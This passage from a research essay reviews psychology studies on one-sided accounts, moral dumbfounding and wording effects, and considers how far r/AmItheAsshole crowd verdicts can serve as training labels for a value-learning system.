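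In one of the disputes, David Thornton, a union representative, visited a drugstore to talk to employees. The manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract allowed the store to require this, but nobody had enforced it before. Thornton said he would rather be arrested than change his routine. The manager called the police, who handcuffed Thornton, and the store was later sued for false arrest. Thornton's side argued that the store had changed a long-standing practice and used the arrest to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the contract gave the manager the right to make the demand and that the change of policy was irrelevant.

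Most people could guess either side's argument from the background, as the researchers intended. The researchers also told students repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had seen both sides and that each student had been randomly assigned one side to see. If people can correct for a missing side at all, they should be able to do so under these conditions.

| What students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff (of 20) | Width of 90% range (votes) | Average size of error (percentage points) |
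|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Background and plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Background and defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Everything | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 1.0 more plaintiff votes in 20 than fully informed students did, while those who had read only the defendant's arguments expected 1.8 fewer. The two groups' estimates of how the same jurors had voted differed by 2.8 votes, or 14 percentage points.

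The fully informed students are the benchmark here, but they weren't especially accurate. The errors that Brenner and colleagues report imply that jurors favoured the plaintiff slightly less than half the time, so these students guessed nearly two votes too high. Those who read only the defendant's side probably did as well as the jurors in the last column because their bias offset this general tilt towards plaintiffs.

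The third column comes from asking students for a low and a high estimate that they felt 90% sure the true number lay between. Someone who has read half the arguments has more to be unsure about and should give a wider range, but the one-sided students gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1 for the jury. The direction of this difference matters more than its size. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and a range that covers half the scale doesn't show great certainty. Brenner and colleagues attribute the narrower ranges to coherence, because a single side's case contains nothing that conflicts with it.

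Practice seemed to make matters worse. As the students moved through the six disputes, the ranges widened among those who saw both sides and narrowed among the others. A regular forum reader reads hundreds of one-sided stories and almost never learns the other person's side. Six disputes in one sitting are weak evidence about such a reader, but they give no reason to expect that experience alone makes readers more cautious.

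### When the bias grows and what shrinks it

The gap between the plaintiff's readers and the defendant's readers averaged 2.8 votes, but it was 0.5 in one dispute and 5.9 in another. The gap was largest where a separate group of students had rated the two sides' arguments as about equally persuasive, and smaller where the jury was nearly unanimous. The correlation between the gap and the difference in persuasiveness was −0.75, though this figure is rough because there were only six disputes.

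The bias was small in disputes that were lopsided to people who had heard both sides. A lopsided verdict on the forum doesn't show that the bias is small, because a close dispute can also look lopsided to people who have heard only one side. In the last of the experiments, students who read only the plaintiff's side of one civil dispute expected him to get 15.7 votes in 20, while those who read only the defendant's side expected him to get 5.9. A researcher who kept only the posts on which forum voters strongly agree, to get cleaner labels, would therefore not remove the disputes where the missing side matters most.

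Brenner and colleagues also tried a livelier presentation. They filmed two actors delivering the arguments in the two civil disputes like lawyers' closing speeches, for nearly four minutes each, and showed the films to 203 students. Predictions averaged 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's speech, 7.7 after the defendant's and 9.9 after both. Ranges were again narrower among students who heard one side (7.9 votes) than among those who heard both (8.6).

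The gap of 4.9 votes can't be compared directly with the 2.8 in the first experiment, because the films covered only two of the six disputes, one of which had produced the largest gap in writing. For those two disputes, the written gap was 3.6, and it was 7.1 in a later test with Stanford students. The two written results therefore differed from each other by more than the film result differed from either. One-sided material biased people every time, but the size of the bias varied too much between groups for any single figure to apply to the forum.

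The 7.1-vote gap comes from the final experiment, in which 149 Stanford students each read one dispute from the plaintiff's side and the other from the defendant's. Half simply made their predictions. The other half first said whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, and their gap was 2.7 votes, 62% smaller.

In one dispute, the plaintiff's readers seem to have thought about the defendant's case and found it good. They predicted 10.5 votes without the question, which is already almost an even split, and 8.6 with it. The question may instead have made readers cautious and moved them towards an even split, but that doesn't fit these numbers well.

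Students also thought the side they hadn't heard was about as strong as the one they had, rating it 2.8 on average on a five-point scale where 3 meant equally strong. 60% said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, although in the earlier experiments people who had seen both were less confident. Most of these students held sensible beliefs about missing arguments but didn't use them until somebody asked.

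### When nobody mentions the gap

Brenner's students knew that a side was missing, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied people who didn't. They recruited 1,261 Americans online to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay put and hope for rain. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups each read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments, without being told that anything was missing.

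Among people who saw all the arguments, 55% recommended a merger, compared with 88% of those who saw only the case for it and 23% of those who saw only the case against. People who saw one side rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as those who saw both. They were also more confident in their recommendation, scoring 71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for the fully informed group.

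A sceptic can fairly object that this was bound to happen, since nobody can allow for arguments they don't know exist. Gehlbach and colleagues raise this objection and answer that people are often in that position in everyday life. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment measures how people act on partial information more than whether they could correct for it. When asked how curious they would be to read a second article, participants averaged 70 out of 100, which suggests they hadn't entirely made up their minds.

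Some of the people who had read half the arguments then read the other half. Gehlbach and colleagues had wrongly predicted that first impressions would last. About two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the groups then recommended a merger about as often as people who had seen everything from the start. This suggests that an omitted fact would still change minds on a forum if somebody supplied it, at least when readers had no prior opinion on the subject.

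Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Brenner's experiments, which matters because the study dates from 1996 and used students. Gehlbach and colleagues had run a similar experiment before this one, with similar results, but they asked a different question. A related finding, reported in Klein and O'Brien's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), held up when Holzmeister and colleagues reran 26 online experiments in 2024. Only 14 of the 26 produced a significant effect in the original direction. None of this confirms the size of the bias Brenner found, but it makes the general pattern easier to believe.

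### Readers who notice the narrator's stake

Readers in the experiments with missing arguments had no special reason to distrust the side they heard, but forum readers do, because the poster has a stake in the verdict. In *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount self-serving wording when the speaker's motive is obvious.

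In the first of five experiments, 600 participants read an invented news report about a student who accuses another of sexual assault. Everyone read the same description of the alleged assault. In some versions, the headline quoted the accused man calling himself "a victim of false allegations". In others, the newspaper called him a victim, the accuser was called a victim instead, or neither student was. Participants then rated their empathy for each student, how believable and how responsible each was, and how much harm each had suffered.

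The accused man gained support by calling himself the victim, even though his motive for doing so was obvious. The label is close to pure spin because it leaves the accusation unchanged, though it also repeats his denial, which a reader may count as information.

The victim language, though, reliably affected only the participants who cited it when the researchers asked what had influenced them, and not those who cited another part of the report. Some readers may treat the word as information while others ignore or reject it. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because participants chose what to cite after making their ratings, and someone swayed by a word is more likely to mention it. If readers do differ in this way, the share of YTA votes on a post with slanted wording combines the votes of people who accept the wording and people who discount it, and may not match the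 share in either group.

Flusberg and colleagues describe earlier research on a tactic in which an accused person denies the accusation, attacks the accuser and claims to be the real victim. Teaching people about the tactic reduced its effect on them. Together with Brenner's question about the unseen side, this suggests that readers can often correct for a one-sided narrator but need a prompt to do so.

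### From the mock jury to the forum

Brenner and colleagues gave every participant the facts in a neutral background paragraph, and the arguments added almost no new facts. (In the drugstore dispute, the store's side does add a reason for the new policy, that the visits took too much time.) The bias they found therefore came from one-sided argument, with the facts held nearly constant. On the forum, the poster supplies the facts as well as the case for the defence, and Stillwell and Baumeister found that narrators distort a story mainly by leaving facts out. A reader can easily imagine what a store's lawyer would say about a contract, but can only guess that a sentence about one yogurt leaves out three months of missing yogurts.

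Brenner's students also heard one side by chance, so they could infer nothing about the other side's strength from its absence. A poster chooses what to reveal. If posters leave out facts that would hurt them, readers should correct by more than Brenner's students needed to. People who correct too little when the side is chosen by chance will probably fall further short when the poster chooses what they hear.

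Forum readers also have a different task from Brenner's students, who had to predict how informed people had voted and so had to allow for the other side. Forum readers give their own verdicts, and nobody asks them to imagine how they would vote if the roommate could reply. Some may deliberately make no correction for the missing side, because they take the question to be about the story as told.

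In other ways, forum readers are better placed than Brenner's students. They know that the poster is a party to the quarrel, whereas the students had no grounds for trusting one side less than the other. Posts often contain admissions that no lawyer would volunteer. Forum readers also see one another's comments, and a comment near the top such as "I'd love to hear your roommate's version" is much like the question that cut the bias by 62%. But it can help only those who read it before they make up their minds, and if the first popular comment congratulates the poster, such a comment may never appear. Some readers need no prompting and doubt even facts that a neutral author has supplied, as the Julie and Mark story will show.

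Forum readers who try to judge the events behind a post probably correct too little for omitted facts. The evidence is indirect, since no experiment described here gave people forum posts along with a record of what the poster left out.

### What a partial correction does to the label

The yogurt example makes it possible to see what incomplete correction would do. A reader who takes the story as told puts blame at 0.10, and one who fully allows for a hidden habit puts it at 0.66. Let λ be the fraction of this correction that readers actually make. The YTA share is then

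0.10 + λ × (0.66 − 0.10) = 0.10 + 0.56λ

At λ = 0.5 the share is 0.38, and the label is NTA. The label changes to YTA only when λ passes 0.71, so a crowd could make two thirds of the right correction and still produce the same label as a crowd that believed every word.

A value learner that sees the 0.38 will go wrong whichever simple assumption it makes. If it assumes that readers judged the story as told, it concludes that 38% of people condemn eating a single yogurt, when the true figure in the example is 10%. If it assumes that readers corrected fully, and it knows the 10% figure, it has to solve

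0.38 = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × b(habit)

and gets 0.50 for the habit, when the true figure is 0.90. The first assumption makes people look too strict about small offences, and the second makes them look too tolerant of large ones.

λ can't be calculated from Brenner's results. They measure the bias left after whatever correction students made, but no group judged one side as though there were no other, so the bias before correction is unknown. The results also varied widely between disputes and between groups of students, so one λ is unlikely to fit every post.

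Asking readers what they believe would help to separate their norms from their guesses, but it is difficult. A reader who makes half the correction votes as if the probability of a habit were 0.35. If asked directly, the same reader might think it through and answer 0.70, much as Brenner's students gave sensible ratings of the unseen side once they had to. A researcher who put 0.70 into the formula would be using a belief that played no part in the vote. Asking before the vote, however, may change the vote.

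Researchers could make use of that second problem by showing the same posts to two random groups and asking one of them, before it votes, whether the other party's account would make the poster look better or worse. If the two groups voted almost alike, readers would either be judging the story as told or already be allowing for the other side. If the group that was asked the question voted YTA clearly more often, that would suggest readers can correct for the missing side more than they ordinarily do. It still wouldn't prove that they had been trying to judge the events, since the question might have given them that idea. To rule this out, researchers would need to tell both groups to judge what really happened, and ask only one of them about the missing side.

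## The Julie and Mark story: readers who doubt the facts they are given

Readers of one-sided disputes corrected too little for arguments they hadn't seen, but readers can also reject facts the author has stated outright. The best-known example is a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used in his research. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt asked participants whether it was OK for them to have sex.

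Haidt and two colleagues designed the story to rule out the harms that people usually cite against incest. In 2000, they interviewed 31 students, and an interviewer argued with those who condemned the siblings. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the birth control. At the start, 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end only 32% did. Many of the rest ran out of reasons and said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

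Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgment, with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. He took it as evidence that moral judgments come from quick feelings such as disgust rather than from reasoning. But this assumes that the students were judging the story as told, in which nobody gets hurt. If they privately thought the siblings would suffer, they had a reason, and they were judging events they had inferred.

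### What readers believed

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found four claims, from 0 to 100. They mostly believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average). They found it less believable that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship wouldn't suffer (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them (20). Nobody had asked these students for a verdict, so they weren't defending one they had just given.

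The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had, and 21 of them condemned the siblings. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None changed their verdict, but they dropped most of their reasons. Of the 21, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

These students met Haidt's criteria for dumbfounding. But at the end of the interview, all 21 said they couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred. They had accepted the stipulation of no harm when they gave their reasons, but apparently not when they judged the act.

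Doubt about the consequences didn't by itself lead to condemnation, because five of the seven students who did not condemn the siblings shared it. Doubt about the relationship separated the two groups much better:

| Could the student believe that the relationship wouldn't suffer? | Students | Condemned the siblings |
|---|---|---|
| No | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Yes | 8 | 2 (25%) |

Overall, 75% condemned the siblings. A value learner that took the text at face value would infer that three quarters of people condemn sex between siblings even when it leaves their relationship intact. But among the eight students who believed the relationship would stay intact, only a quarter condemned the siblings. The value learner would be making the same error as in the yogurt example, this time with real readers. However, eight students is a very small sample, and they may also have had more permissive norms.

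In a third study, Royzman and colleagues collected verdicts from 53 students and asked about their beliefs four weeks later. Students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected were much more likely to have condemned them (a correlation of 0.60). Disgust was more weakly related to the verdict and no longer predicted it significantly once the researchers accounted for that doubt.

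Only 14 of the 53 students accepted that no harm would follow and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings, and the researchers interviewed them. One withdrew her verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he himself did not. The fourth was the only one of the 53 who was dumbfounded.

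The study doesn't show that everyone else condemned the siblings because they expected harm. Of the students, 42% said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed, and they could have accepted every word of the story and still condemned the siblings. People may also condemn the siblings first and come to believe in harm as a result. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their interviews, and a four-week delay doesn't rule it out. If it is common, the students' doubts are weaker evidence of why they reached their verdicts.

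### The defence of dumbfounding

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), object that people readily agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. In their example, a man turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and he replies, "Yeah exactly!" McHugh and colleagues also point out that Royzman and colleagues reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one by confronting people with their contradictions, which is a form of social pressure.

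The researchers ran three online studies with 723 participants in total. Participants read the story, gave a verdict and wrote down their reasons before they saw any counterarguments. Later they chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted those who couldn't think of a reason as dumbfounded.

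The result depends heavily on who is eligible to count as dumbfounded:

| Who is eligible | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Only people who endorsed neither a harm-based nor a norm-based reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Also people who endorsed such a reason but hadn't written it down themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

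The middle row follows Royzman's rule. McHugh and colleagues argue that the rule excludes too many people, because in each study it also removed over half of the participants who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. The reasons those participants had endorsed clearly hadn't led them to condemn anybody.

This is a good argument against treating every endorsed reason as the cause of a verdict. But one reader can expect the siblings to regret what they did and still think it was their own business, while another condemns them because of the same expectation. People may also have doubts they don't write down, so the last row may count some people who did have a reason as dumbfounded.

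McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people applied the harm principle consistently, by asking whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. In the second study, only one participant endorsed the principle, gave it as a reason and applied it consistently. The test is demanding because someone can object to risking a family relationship for one night's pleasure without objecting to rugby. The researchers acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

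Dumbfounding probably exists, since 9 of 84 people in the largest study were dumbfounded even under Royzman's rule. McHugh and colleagues themselves conclude that it is less widespread than early reports suggested. Royzman's main criticism also still holds. In each of the three online studies, more than 80% of participants either doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking a norm for fun is wrong regardless of harm. Haidt's original result therefore can't show that most people condemn the siblings without a reason.

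Some people who can't give a reason for their verdict may be judging the siblings rather than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgment of someone's character than when justifying a judgment of a harmless but offensive act.

### When "will die" doesn't mean certain death

Similar doubts arise in sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues report seven studies with 968 participants in total. Even when participants were told that an action would have a particular result, they substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

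Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured such estimates in two dilemmas. In one, a truck driver can hit a bystander to avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person over a cliff. In the second experiment, the instructions told the 401 participants who would live and who would die under each choice, but they still gave estimates well below 100%.

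The belief percentages in this table come from the model Shou and Song fitted to the answers. The expected number of survivors is calculated from those percentages, assuming for simplicity that the five people live or die together.

| | Truck | Hostages |
|---|---|---|
| Five survive if the one is killed | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if chosen for killing | 80% | 86% |
| Five die if the participant refuses | 74% | 68% |
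| The one survives if the participant refuses | 62% | 40% |
| Expected survivors out of six, killing | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected survivors out of six, refusing | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Participants who preferred killing, when those were the only options | 73% | 41% |

In both dilemmas, killing one person is supposed to save five. But participants estimated that, on average, killing would save about two extra people in the truck dilemma and almost nobody in the hostage dilemma, perhaps because few people trust a gangster to keep his word. Once Shou and Song accounted for these estimates, the remaining difference in choices between the dilemmas was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant in their smaller first experiment. A researcher who took the stated outcomes at face value might attribute the difference in choices to a horror of pushing someone with one's own hands.

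Shou and Song conclude that beliefs can't fully explain the choices, because almost everyone who refused to kill still had a higher expected value for killing. But their formula, as printed, subtracts the chance that a potential victim survives, when a count of survivors should add it. Adding it leaves the average participant in the hostage dilemma with little to gain from killing, which weakens their argument.

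Participants might also have adjusted their estimates to justify their choices. To test this, Shou and Song gave some of them a third option in which nobody would die. About nine in ten took it, so they didn't have to justify killing or refusing to kill, but their estimates were similar to everyone else's.

*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, a follow-up by Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), provides better evidence that beliefs about outcomes don't fully explain people's verdicts. Across 18 standard dilemmas, participants who were more confident that killing one person would save five were more willing to endorse it. But participants were still less willing to kill in dilemmas classed as "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge, after the researchers accounted for their estimates. In just 14% of cases, participants rated the five as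 certain to survive if the one was killed.

The same researchers then randomly assigned 272 people to read either that outcomes "will" happen or that they had a "100%" chance of happening. Support for killing was 4 to 14 percentage points higher with "100%" in each of the seven dilemmas they tabulate. In the footbridge dilemma, it was 43% with "100%" and 36% with "will". Random assignment makes this better evidence that perceived certainty changes verdicts than a correlation would be. But percentages may also make a dilemma feel more like arithmetic, which could raise support for killing without changing anyone's beliefs about the outcome.

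These studies don't give a single figure for how much of a moral judgment depends on inferred facts. Beliefs about outcomes may account for much of the difference between the truck and hostage dilemmas, but the type of dilemma still mattered in the larger set.

### From the siblings to the flatmates

Readers who overrule an author with no stake in the verdict may still believe a partial narrator who makes a less surprising claim, because how surprising a claim is may matter more than who makes it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true before hearing it from anyone. Suppose also that a neutral author is five times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, while a partial narrator is only twice as likely. The reader would then give the claim a probability of 83% after hearing it from the neutral author, or 67% after hearing it from the partial narrator.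 If the reader had started at 5%, hearing the claim from the neutral author would raise the probability only to 21%.

With these invented numbers, the reader trusts a flatmate's self-interested account of an ordinary quarrel far more than a neutral psychologist's account of happy incest. The comparison is also slightly misleading, because Haidt made up the characters and readers had no reason to suspect him of lying about them. They seem to have had trouble setting aside what they knew about families, which isn't the same as distrusting a narrator. The Julie and Mark studies therefore show that readers can judge events they infer, but not how often forum readers do so.

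The studies suggest that readers are most likely to doubt a post's claims about how an act affects people. Royzman's student participants largely believed that the siblings would keep their secret, but not that their relationship would be unharmed. On the forum, readers may likewise accept that the poster ate a yogurt but doubt that the roommate "didn't really mind". WIBTA posts should be especially open to this kind of doubt, because the poster hasn't acted yet, so all the consequences are predictions.

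Some readers write in the comments accompanying the votes that they don't believe the poster, but a comment that doesn't question the story is weak evidence that its author accepted it. Royzman's students kept their doubts to themselves because they thought the interviewer wanted them to assume that no harm had occurred. A forum reader who thinks it is the moderators' job to check whether posts are true could also keep quiet about their doubts, and still vote YTA because of what they suspect.

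## The poster as character and as narrator in 38,060 posts

Readers don't always state their doubts in comments, but researchers can also check which features of a post correlate with blame. If readers judge the telling as well as the conduct, two posters who did the same thing could get different verdicts because of their wording. Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Author as Character and Narrator*, tried to separate these influences. They measured which features of the poster as a character, and as the narrator, correlated with a YTA verdict.

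### What the researchers measured

For the poster as a character, Giorgi and colleagues began with age and gender, which posters often give in a shorthand such as "me (51F)". They used published lists of verbs to score power (control over the world) and agency (control over oneself). For example, a poster who excludes somebody has power over them, while a poster who dreads somebody is in that person's power. To trace the emotional arc, they used software to rate how positive the sentences about the poster were from the beginning of the story to the end. Finally, they recorded the order of the verbs as an event chain.

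The narrator features cover the text as a whole. They include pronouns, words linked to eight emotions such as fear and disgust, and how concrete and familiar the vocabulary is. The researchers also counted 2,726 individual words that each appeared in at least 1% of the posts.

The researchers started with nearly 960,000 threads from June 2013 to June 2021 and found a crowd verdict for 216,318 of them. They kept only NTA and YTA posts with at least 20 comments and at least 500 words, which is longer than a typical post on the forum. That left 38,060 posts, 76.5% of them NTA and 23.5% YTA.

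Giorgi and colleagues then tested each feature separately with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a YTA verdict change with the feature, and corrected for the large number of tests. They report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the average YTA post and the average NTA post in standard deviations. These are some of the strongest:

| Feature | Examples | More common in | Effect size |
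|---|---|---|---|
| "my" | | NTA posts | 0.27 |
| Family words | mom, dad, son | NTA posts | 0.24 |
| "edit" | | YTA posts | 0.24 |
| Insight words | know, feel, think | YTA posts | 0.22 |
| Reasoning words | but, if, because | YTA posts | 0.22 |
| Tentative words | if, or, some | YTA posts | 0.18 |
| First-person singular words | I, me, my | NTA posts | 0.17 |

An effect of 0.25 is small. If a feature follows a bell curve, a random YTA post will have more of it than a random NTA post about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A post one standard deviation above average on such a feature would have roughly a 28% chance of a YTA verdict, compared with about 23% for an average post.

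The character features had weaker effects, none above about 0.15. Blamed posters were more often older and male, and the other people in their stories were more often younger and female. Blamed posters also had less power and agency in their stories, and the sentences about them were more positive throughout. The researchers entered a zero for posters who didn't disclose their age or gender, which understates the effects of both. The effect sizes alone therefore don't show that narration matters more than character.

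### Wording depends on what happened

Giorgi and colleagues conclude that blamed narrators tell emotional, opinionated stories with fewer concrete facts, and that readers may find such stories less truthful. They admit that much of this is conjecture. The main difficulty with their interpretation is that people with different things to report use different words.

"My" is the word most strongly associated with NTA, followed by "mom", "dad", "family" and "parents". Stories about relatives contain many phrases like "my mom", so the pronoun may just reflect the topic. "Girlfriend" and "wife" are associated with YTA, perhaps also because of topic. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) found in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* that commenters were less likely to vote NTA on stories about romance than on any other topic, even after accounting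 for the ages and genders of posters and commenters.

The same problem affects the emotion words. Negative words and words linked to fear are associated with NTA verdicts, while words linked to disgust, trust, anticipation and surprise are associated with YTA verdicts. Frightened narrators may win sympathy, but people who have been treated badly also have more frightening things to describe. "Yelling", "refused" and "demanded" are all more common in NTA posts. Giorgi and colleagues count these words as narration, although the words mostly describe what somebody did.

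Some of the explanations also came after the results. The researchers had expected frequent use of "I" to go with YTA, as a sign of self-centredness. When it went with NTA instead, they suggested that readers see it as a sign of accountability. Both ideas are plausible but predict opposite verdicts, which is a reason not to put much weight on either.

These effects could arise even if readers ignored wording and voted only on conduct, as long as people who behave badly write slightly differently from people who behave well. In this sample, an effect size of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.105 between a feature and the label. If conduct had a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.21 with the feature (both invented figures), the feature would have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 with the label through conduct alone.

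The event chain, which was meant to capture what happened, had no significant relationship with the verdict. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that the stories are too varied for it to work, but the measure is also very crude. It reduces each event to the stem of its verb, sorts the verbs into three groups by how early they tend to appear in a story, and checks whether a post's sequence looks more like the typical NTA sequence or the typical YTA one. "I ate her yogurt" and "she ate my yogurt" look identical under this method, so it can't show whether readers care who did what to whom.

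Adding more posts can't solve the problem either, because style and conduct would overlap just as much in a larger sample. Researchers would have to change the narration while keeping the events fixed, as some later experiments do.

### Text written after the votes

"Edit" is the word most strongly tied to YTA. Posters use it to mark additions to their original text, and Giorgi and colleagues note, from general experience of Reddit, that people tend to make these additions when commenters criticise them. If so, the votes influenced the text, because posters wrote the word in response to being blamed.

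Several other items on the list may have the same origin. The colon (effect size 0.16) and "thanks" (0.11) would both appear in an addition such as "Edit: thanks for the replies, I can see I was wrong". "Realize", "admit", "perspective" and "feedback" are also more common in YTA posts. Some of the insight words that seem to mark an opinionated narrator may therefore come from posters who had already read the comments and changed their minds.

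Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, assume the opposite. They found that posts whose authors receive favourable judgments get higher scores on other Reddit forums, and they argue that this correlation is causal, partly on the grounds that a post's text typically doesn't change after people vote. That may be true of most posts, but the exceptions won't be random if people mainly edit when the votes are going against them.

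A value learner trained on the final text could learn that apologising or thanking readers is a sign of guilt. Its predictions would look good on other edited posts but fail on a new story with no votes yet. Researchers could delete everything after the word "edit", but some edits supply an omitted fact that later readers knew when they voted. The best solution would be to save each version of the post and match every vote to the version that the reader saw.

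### Who acts and who is acted upon

Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, took a narrower approach to 22,795 posts from November 2018 to April 2019. They started from dyadic morality, a psychological theory in which people see a wrong as one party (the agent) harming another (the patient), and blame the agent but not the patient.

Software identified the agents, patients and any passive constructions in each sentence. In one of the researchers' examples, a poster writes "I was removed from the bridal party".

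| Share that refers to the poster | YTA posts | NTA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| Patients | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Subjects of passive verbs | 37.4% | 45.8% |

The effects for agents and patients are in the direction the theory predicts but tiny. They reach statistical significance because the posts contain so many sentences, and the test treats each use as independent even when many come from the same person.

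The passive result is larger. Earlier experiments had suggested that a victim seems more responsible when they are the grammatical subject, as in "X was threatened by Y", so Zhou and colleagues expected first-person passives to go with YTA. Instead, the passives went with NTA. One likely reason is that someone who has been wronged, such as a bridesmaid whose friend drops her from the wedding, also has a reason to use the passive. In the experiments, researchers could describe the same event in two ways, but forum posts differ in their events as well as their wording.

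Zhou and colleagues conclude that readers seem to judge posters by how they present themselves as well as by the content of their posts. Their prediction test only weakly supports this. A model using only post length scored 0.55 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Adding the agent and patient features raised the score to 0.56, and adding the passive features instead lowered it to 0.54.

They also suggest that posters who feel guilty may describe the situation differently, and that commenters may respond to this self-blame rather than to what the poster did. Such commenters are, in effect, accepting the poster's own verdict instead of judging the conduct or the poster's general character.

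Zhou and colleagues and Giorgi and colleagues measured different things, which explains why their results seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues counted how often the poster was the one acting, whatever the verb, and found that blamed posters were agents slightly more often. Giorgi and colleagues looked at how much control the verb implied, and found that blamed posters had less agency.

Giorgi and colleagues use a sentence similar to "I needed the money", but about a friend, as an example of low agency. Zhou and colleagues would probably count the speaker of "I needed the money" as an agent, since one of their examples of an agent is a poster who doesn't "want" a fiancé to look after freeloaders. A blamed poster could therefore be the subject of more sentences, but with verbs that convey less agency. The frequent use of "think", "feel" and "know" in YTA posts would fit this explanation.

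The samples also differ, so the two studies might have reached different results even if they had used the same measure. The posts in Zhou's study averaged between 333 and 384 words and punctuation marks, so most would have been too short for Giorgi's. In Zhou's study, 40.3% of posts were judged YTA, compared with 23.5% in Giorgi's.

The results are harder to reconcile with one of Giorgi and colleagues' explanations, that blamed posters lack agency because they portray themselves as victims. If blamed posters commonly did this, they should be patients more often, but Zhou and colleagues found that they were patients slightly less often.

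### Unreliable narrators

The literary critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "unreliable narrator" in 1961 for a narrator who doesn't speak or act in line with the norms of the work, meaning the values the author seems to hold. He had in mind narrators who are mistaken, or who believe they have qualities the author denies them, rather than narrators who lie.

This definition is hard to apply to a forum post. The author of a novel can plant clues that let readers see past the narrator, but a post has no separate author behind the narrator. Readers who distrust the poster have to rely on the poster's slips, their own values and what they know about quarrels.

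Later critics have tried to make the idea more precise. Per Krogh Hansen, writing in 2007, distinguished several types by where the reader's doubt comes from. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, used three of them to build TUNA, a collection of 817 short first-person texts:

- Intra-narrational unreliability comes from verbal tics in the narrator's own account, such as "I think", a digression, a defensive tone or an admission of bias.
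- Inter-narrational unreliability comes from a second point of view. Another character may contradict the narrator, or the narrator may describe an unreliable younger self without showing any sign of having changed.
- Inter-textual unreliability comes from a resemblance to a stock character, namely the naïf, the madman, the rogue (or pícaro) or the clown.

Ten annotators, all graduates or students of English literature, labelled the texts. At least two read each text, and they discussed any disagreements until they agreed on a label or a third annotator decided. Before these discussions, their agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for a subjective task, but the figures cover the whole collection, and agreement on the forum posts alone could have been higher or lower.

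The collection includes 112 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. The annotators found signs of unreliability in most of them, and more often than in the other texts:

| Sign of unreliability | Forum posts | Blog posts | Hotel reviews | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics | 87% | 71% | 52% | 53% |
| A second point of view | 72% | 40% | 7% | 17% |
| A stock character | 86% | 59% | 37% | 53% |

The forum's format explains much of the difference between the posts and the fiction extracts, so the result doesn't show that nearly nine in ten posters are untrustworthy. A single type of tic is enough for the label, and the forum posts were on average about twice as long as the fiction extracts, so their narrators had more chances to produce one. An admission of fault also counts as a tic, and people post on this forum to ask whether they were at fault. In one of the researchers' examples, the annotator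 supports the label by quoting a passage that ends with "Am I the asshole?"

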